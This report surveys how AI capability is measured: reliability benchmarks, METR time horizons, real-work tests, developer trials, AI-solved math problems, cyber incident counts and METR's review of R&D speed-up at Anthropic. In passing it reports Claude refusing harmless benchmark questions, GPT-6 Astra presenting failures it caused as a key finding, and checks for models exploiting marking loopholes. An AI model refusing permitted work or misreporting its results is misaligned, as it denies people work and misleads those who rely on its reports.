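The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They then made each question into a family by writing variants that changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image but required the same skill. Four people answered each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers removed any question that fewer than three of them got right. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as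 ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. The final test has 136 families of four questions each, or 544 questions, and the researchers keep about 80% of them private to prevent leaks.

Each model answered every question six times. The stricter of the two main scores is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in total. If c of the six attempts at a question were correct, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is:

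(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

This gives 100% when all six attempts were correct, 33% for five, 7% for four, and zero for three or fewer. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions, so a model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts at a family has an ordinary score of 96% but a strict score of 33%.

| Model | Single attempts | All 16 attempts in a family |
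|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Part of that difference comes from Claude refusing to answer some harmless questions, and its strict score would be 67.4% if refusals counted as correct.

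An average hides failures partly because it doesn't show how they are distributed. Two models could both score 97% but fail in different ways. If one always fails the same 3% of questions, each in a different family, and always gets the rest right, its strict score is 88% and its users can learn which questions to avoid. If the other has a 3% chance of failing on any attempt at any question, its strict score is about 61% and users can't tell which answers to check. Kelly and colleagues found both patterns. On average, questions that a model always got wrong accounted for about half of the shortfall in its strict score, and questions that it sometimes got right accounted for the rest.

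The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer did little to prevent these errors. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions.

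These results don't measure how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that some models had failed. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so the questions weren't chosen to target those models directly, but newer models may share the weaknesses of older ones. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that stayed in the test, which is less often than the best models were on the whole test, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly.

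## The length of tasks that AI can complete

A benchmark score is a percentage, and it is hard to judge from that how large a job a model could take on. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a person, a scale most people already understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### Measuring a time horizon

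*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies to make it run much faster takes eight hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

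To find these times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. The attempts for the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total.

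METR then gives the model a scaffold and tests it on a small, separate set of tasks to find a setup that works well. It runs the model about six times on each main task. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure, and staff review any attempt in which the model may have exploited a loophole in the marking.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve σ that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses:

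probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. The table shows an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6.

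| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

This curve crosses 80% at about 48 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The invented model's 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

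### What a horizon of several hours does not mean

A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of paid work, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all four-hour jobs.

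METR does not count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The human times come from people as new to the task as a freelancer or new employee would be. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take someone familiar with the code about 30 to 95 minutes.

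The 50% is also easy to misread. It is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps an attacker less than the earlier calculation implied, because that calculation assumed independent attempts. However, a model that fails a task six times may still be able to complete it once in a hundred attempts.

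### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240).

Kwa and colleagues read through some of the failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in half of its failures. o1's failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's, because it had completed more of the easy ones.

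METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. On this larger set, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, though these rates differ from METR's earlier ones partly because the tasks changed.

The best models soon outgrew that collection too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take more than a year to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

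METR published a new version of its evaluations on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has also become more difficult. Faisal (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

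A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two rates METR reported in January. The new figure shows that the fast growth of recent years continued on longer tasks, but it isn't enough on its own to show that progress sped up during 2026.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. When a model completes most of these tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the few it fails, and an easy or faulty one can change the result a good deal.

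Adding more long tasks is expensive. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of work to time it. Twenty such tasks would need 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper combined. Some people would also work for a week and fail, so METR would have no completion times to record from their attempts.

The November update also includes METR's own index, the MCI. An index doesn't need human completion times if it estimates each task's difficulty from which models complete it, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. This is useful for tasks that are too long to time. But readers can't convert points on such an index into hours of work, and measurement in hours was the main attraction of the time horizon.

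### Extrapolating the trend

People often use the doubling time to estimate what models will do next. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours now and the trend holds, the best model's horizon m months later will be:

horizon = 16 × 2^(m ÷ d)

Here d is the doubling time in months.

| Months from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 51 hours | 29 hours |
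| 12 | 161 hours | 52 hours |
| 24 | 1,625 hours | 172 hours |

After a year, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person about four working weeks at the faster rate, or a little over one week at the slower rate. After two years, they would be able to complete projects that take a person about ten months at the faster rate, more than nine times as long as at the slower rate.

A mistake about the starting point affects the forecast less than a mistake about the doubling time. If the true horizon today were 7 hours instead of 16, models would reach each later level about four months later than forecast at the faster rate, and about eight months later at the slower rate. That delay stays the same however far ahead one looks, whereas the error from a wrong doubling time grows.

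Both columns assume that the horizon will keep growing exponentially. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. It didn't rely on a curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth. Small differences in the data would therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This makes the past trend little help in predicting when growth will slow.

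### Statistical checks on the trend

Outside researchers have found that the doubling time depends less on METR's choices than the horizons do. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's.

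If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's time horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed when it estimates how long the task takes. Suppose two people finish in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR would record four hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the estimated horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

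Errors that affect only long tasks are more serious, because they don't cancel. Suppose the horizon appears to double every 3.6 months for a year, but METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true times while its estimates for shorter ones are right. One of the year's 3.3 doublings would then come from the error, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have made an error in the opposite direction by giving harder tasks to better engineers, who finished them sooner than an ordinary professional would have. In that case the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

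Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve to the 228 tasks in place of METR's straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range it was close to a straight line. Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, by all twelve measures they used.

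Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The finding mostly affects older models such as GPT-4, whose horizons were a few minutes long.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated each model's general ability at these tasks without converting it into human time, and when they rescaled their results to fit METR's chart, they were almost identical to METR's. So METR's line may be a good record of how ability has grown, even where readers shouldn't take the hours literally.

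The same problem could return with longer tasks. If 20-hour and 100-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would raise the horizon fivefold, and people might mistake it for a leap. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon might seem to stall while models were still improving. A straight-line fit can't reveal either case.

### Software that a program can mark

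Most of METR's tasks involve software, and every task in the 2025 collection was scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored this way. Tests can quickly show whether code works, but there is no such quick check on whether a business plan was wise. AI may therefore be improving faster on METR's tasks than on most work.

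Evidence from other tests fits this worry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and answers in them are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly where answers are harder to check.

METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires the companies that run open models for it not to store the data. This makes it harder for developers to train on the exact tasks, but they can still train on similar ones. As with benchmark scores, the time horizon of a model trained this way will exaggerate how good it is at other work of the same length.

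METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels. This is stronger evidence about the direction of progress than about any particular job. The time a task takes humans isn't always a useful scale, either. Nguyen and Fithian note that it was only weakly related to AI success in METR's own study of video understanding and in other researchers' later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

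The measured speed of growth also depends on which programming tasks researchers choose. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days among models from 2024. The team suggested that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates might be too short for its easier problems, which would make older models look worse and growth look faster.

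Another criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and a definite end, while real work often involves missing information, other people and changing conditions. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of having a program mark it. Companies' measurements of their own work also suggest that models do worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolating METR's chart would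 suggest.

### Work that needs judgement

To take over AI research, AI will have to do more than write code that passes tests. Researchers also choose which questions to pursue, and they may wait months to learn whether they chose well. METR's November update therefore includes tasks with no simple answer to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

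In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models had to rate philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

But models are improving at this kind of work. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

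Nobody can calculate a doubling time from verdicts like these. They show that models improved within a year, but not by how much or how much further models have to go. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts may also disagree about what a good evaluation looks like, and each new model requires more of their time.

Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI will change society gradually, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them. The results only partly support his view. A model that can do a week of programming but can't choose a good research question could still save a researcher a lot of time by doing the programming once the researcher has chosen the question. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is programming and how often the researcher has to step in, neither of which a time horizon measures.

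## Performance in real work, and incidents

The most direct way to find out whether test results carry over to real work is to give models real work. Epoch AI did this with tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Like the staff, the models had to gather background information and use tools. Epoch AI marked the results by hand against the criteria it applies to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

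### Epoch AI's staff standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, which covered newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

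The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy but still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company could not safely rely on a model to check its own work.

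A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the task, because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones and somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these results if an employee had submitted it.

No model passed any task partly because of how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the share of remaining tasks that models pass will stay near zero however much the models improve. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress.

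Other tests of realistic work also find low success rates, but some of the rates are rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives models projects that freelancers have done for pay, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models had better scaffolding, so better models explain only part of the sixfold rise.

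The AA-Briefcase test sets projects that would take several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Because the marking is all-or-nothing, a modest improvement in quality could triple the score. For example, if each task had 20 independent criteria, raising a model's success rate on each criterion from 90% to 95% would raise the share of tasks on which it met all of them from 12% to 36%.

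Even these projects are better specified than most jobs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that reviewers checked that the freelance projects had complete instructions and materials. Office workers often have to find out what the client left out.

### Randomised trials with programmers

Another approach is to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, let experienced open-source programmers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, although the programmers and outside experts had expected it to save substantial time.

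That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but ran into problems. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. METR also could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a programmer had several agents working at once.

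The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, for an average of 20%. If half of those who benefit refuse to join, the average among the rest is 13%.

An outside analysis of the trial data fits this worry. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to be much quicker with AI, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. The estimated effect was therefore larger on the kind of work that people would be least willing to do without AI.

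METR's latest design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

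This study compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. People were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, the figure for Fable 5 is only 1.8. The design is better suited to measuring how fast AI is improving, since METR can repeat it with each new model and multiply the results.

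The speed-up is also a poor measure of how much the results differ, because most of the gains in this kind of work tend to come early. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 make the program 30% faster in eight hours, while people with Fable 5 reach 30% in 4.4 hours but only 33% after eight. The speed-up is still 1.8, but an employer who cared about the finished program would hardly notice the difference.

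METR has also looked for the point at which AI agents working alone stop being better value than people. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. After interviewing two regular contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which costs roughly $2,500.

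GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated the agents' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000, after spending over $10,000 on them. Someone with a budget of $1,000 might do better to pay for one of the stronger agents, but with $10,000 they would do better to hire a person.

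A short test can therefore make an agent look better than a human expert even if the agent would fall behind on a longer project. METR thinks this happens because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and run out of them. Its estimate doesn't cover people and agents working together, and was made before Fable 5.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026 Naam compared projections based on METR's 80% time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside those companies. Because METR had not measured the newest models on very long tasks, he used projections that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon. He also used *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI progress accelerates sharply.

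| Projected 80% horizon, as a multiple of the company's own figure | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for the model the company measured | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Projection for the best model available on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last projection was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

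The first and last rows differ by about a factor of four because a company's model is compared with a stronger one. The gaps of 33 and 41 are the fairer figures, though part of them could also come from comparing different things.

The largest difference between METR's measure and the companies' may be whose working time counts. METR times people who are new to a task, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code. If the companies based task lengths on their own engineers' time, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold, and a 41-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 8-fold.

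Impossible tasks could matter nearly as much, an objection Naam replies to in an addendum. METR checks that people can complete its tasks, but an employee may ask an AI for something that can't be done, or that nobody could do from the instructions given. The invented model from the previous section had an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It does that only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls to about 10 minutes even though the model hasn't changed. If 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

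Together, these two effects could explain most of the gap, but only if the companies measured task length by how long their own staff took and counted impossible requests as failures. Converting index scores to hours adds uncertainty because it relies on a relationship observed in earlier models.

However, part of the gap is probably real because, as Naam points out, benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a program can mark. For an OpenAI engineer deciding what to delegate, 12 minutes may be the more useful figure whatever its cause, since unclear requests are part of the job.

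Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projected horizon. A widening gap is a more serious problem for forecasters than a large but constant one. But four months is a short period, and the work may have changed. When a model improves, employees give it harder tasks, some of which would take a person no longer than the old ones. The success rate could then stay flat while the model became much more useful. To rule this out, a company would have to give each new model the same sample of past requests.

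### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI's real-world output has grown faster than most people expected. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with help from internal Claude models.

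In October, OpenAI released the largest batch of results, 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

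djbinder found that counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general statement, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was 21%. These shares suggest that AI does not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples.

The consequences of failure help explain how models can achieve these results yet can't design an acceptable chart. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the 372 in the release are only about 9% of them. That is a major success in mathematics, because one correct proof settles a question and people can discard the failures. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. An employer who received 4,000 reports, of which 372 were useful, would have to pay people to find the good ones. AI is likely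 to affect the world soonest in work where results are easy to check and a rare success is worth a lot, which includes looking for flaws in software.

The count measures effort as well as ability. OpenAI chose to run its model on thousands of problems and publish the results together, so the timing of the jump depended partly on that decision. A fixed list of famous problems also runs out, like any benchmark. With 32 of the 100 solved, the next six months could bring fewer solutions even if AI improves, because the remaining problems are harder.

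Extending the list of problems would help only a little, because good open problems are scarce. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can produce unlimited questions, such as the value of some distant digit of pi, but hardly any would teach mathematicians anything. A fall in the number of important problems solved might therefore reflect a shortage of good problems.

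### What incident counts measure

For dangerous uses of AI, incident counts are the closest equivalent to counts of solved problems. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold, from at most 7 to 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

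On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency believes these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but used no new methods. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

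Incident counts lag behind capability because attackers first have to get hold of a suitable model, connect it to their tools and choose targets. Victims then have to notice the breach and report it, and an agency has to collect the reports and publish its findings. The British statement came more than two months after the rise began, and the models behind the attacks must have had the necessary capabilities even earlier.

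The number of reports also depends on much more than what AI can do. In simplified form:

reported breaches = attackers × attempts per attacker × share that succeed × share that victims report

If the first three terms each double and the last stays the same, the number of reports rises eightfold, as it did in Japan. Anyone who used the whole rise to measure AI's skill at breaking into networks would overestimate the change in the success rate by a factor of four.

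A change in capability mainly affects the share of attempts that succeed and how many attempts one person can make, while a change in access affects how many people can use a capable model. The British evidence points largely to access, because attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or bought illegally resold access to other models. They could do this without any advance in the best models.

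Motive is harder to observe, but it partly depends on the price of using a model. An attack likely to earn $300 isn't worth $1,000 in model use, but if that price falls 13-fold a year, the attack becomes profitable in less than six months. Political conflict or a rise in ransom payments could also bring in more attackers without any change in AI.

The number of reported incidents can change for reasons unrelated to attackers. A new legal duty to report, a publicity campaign or better detection software would increase it, and a single breach at a company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by leaving decoy computers online and recording every attack on them, because the number of decoys and the recording method stay the same.

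Reports of software flaws may give an earlier signal than breaches. In July, Stewart described a spike in vulnerability disclosures after Claude Mythos arrived, which Epoch AI took as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. That was about two months before the rise in attacks that the British agency described. But disclosures depend on which researchers have access to the model, and they can reduce later harm, since a fixed flaw no longer helps an attacker against an updated system.

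Incident counts work best for harms that are common enough to show a trend and small enough for a society to survive while it collects the data, such as AI-assisted break-ins to company networks. They work poorly for attacks with biological weapons, because the count would stay at zero until the first attack, however close attackers had come.

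## Evidence from inside AI companies

The earliest evidence of a new AI capability usually exists inside the company that trained the model. Staff may use a model for months before customers can, and some models never go on sale. Companies can also give their own researchers far more inference compute than a customer could afford. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that they use about 10,000 times as much as the public does.

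When progress speeds up, public data fall further behind companies' internal models, even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose a company's best model improves by 15 points a year on some index and reaches the public four months after staff start using it. The public model then trails the internal one by 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the delay is still four months, the gap grows to 10 points.

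Companies also choose what to disclose. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its researchers significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a research speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

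A speed-up in AI research matters because it would affect every other trend. Training efficiency would improve faster, loss would fall faster and time horizons would double sooner, so forecasts based on past rates would underestimate progress. Better models could then speed up the work on their successors. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

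### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

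METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including some that readers can't see.

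The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

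That assumption has such a large effect partly because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In the formula behind the Epoch index, a model that goes from 50% to 51% on a benchmark with a slope of one gains 0.04 units of ability, while one that goes from 98% to 99% gains 0.70, more than 17 times as much. When scores are near the maximum, a few questions can therefore determine how fast a company seems to be improving.

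The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was more tentative about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It estimated that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, AI would be responsible for 12 of the 15 extra points. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive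 evidence for this estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI might help. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

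Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

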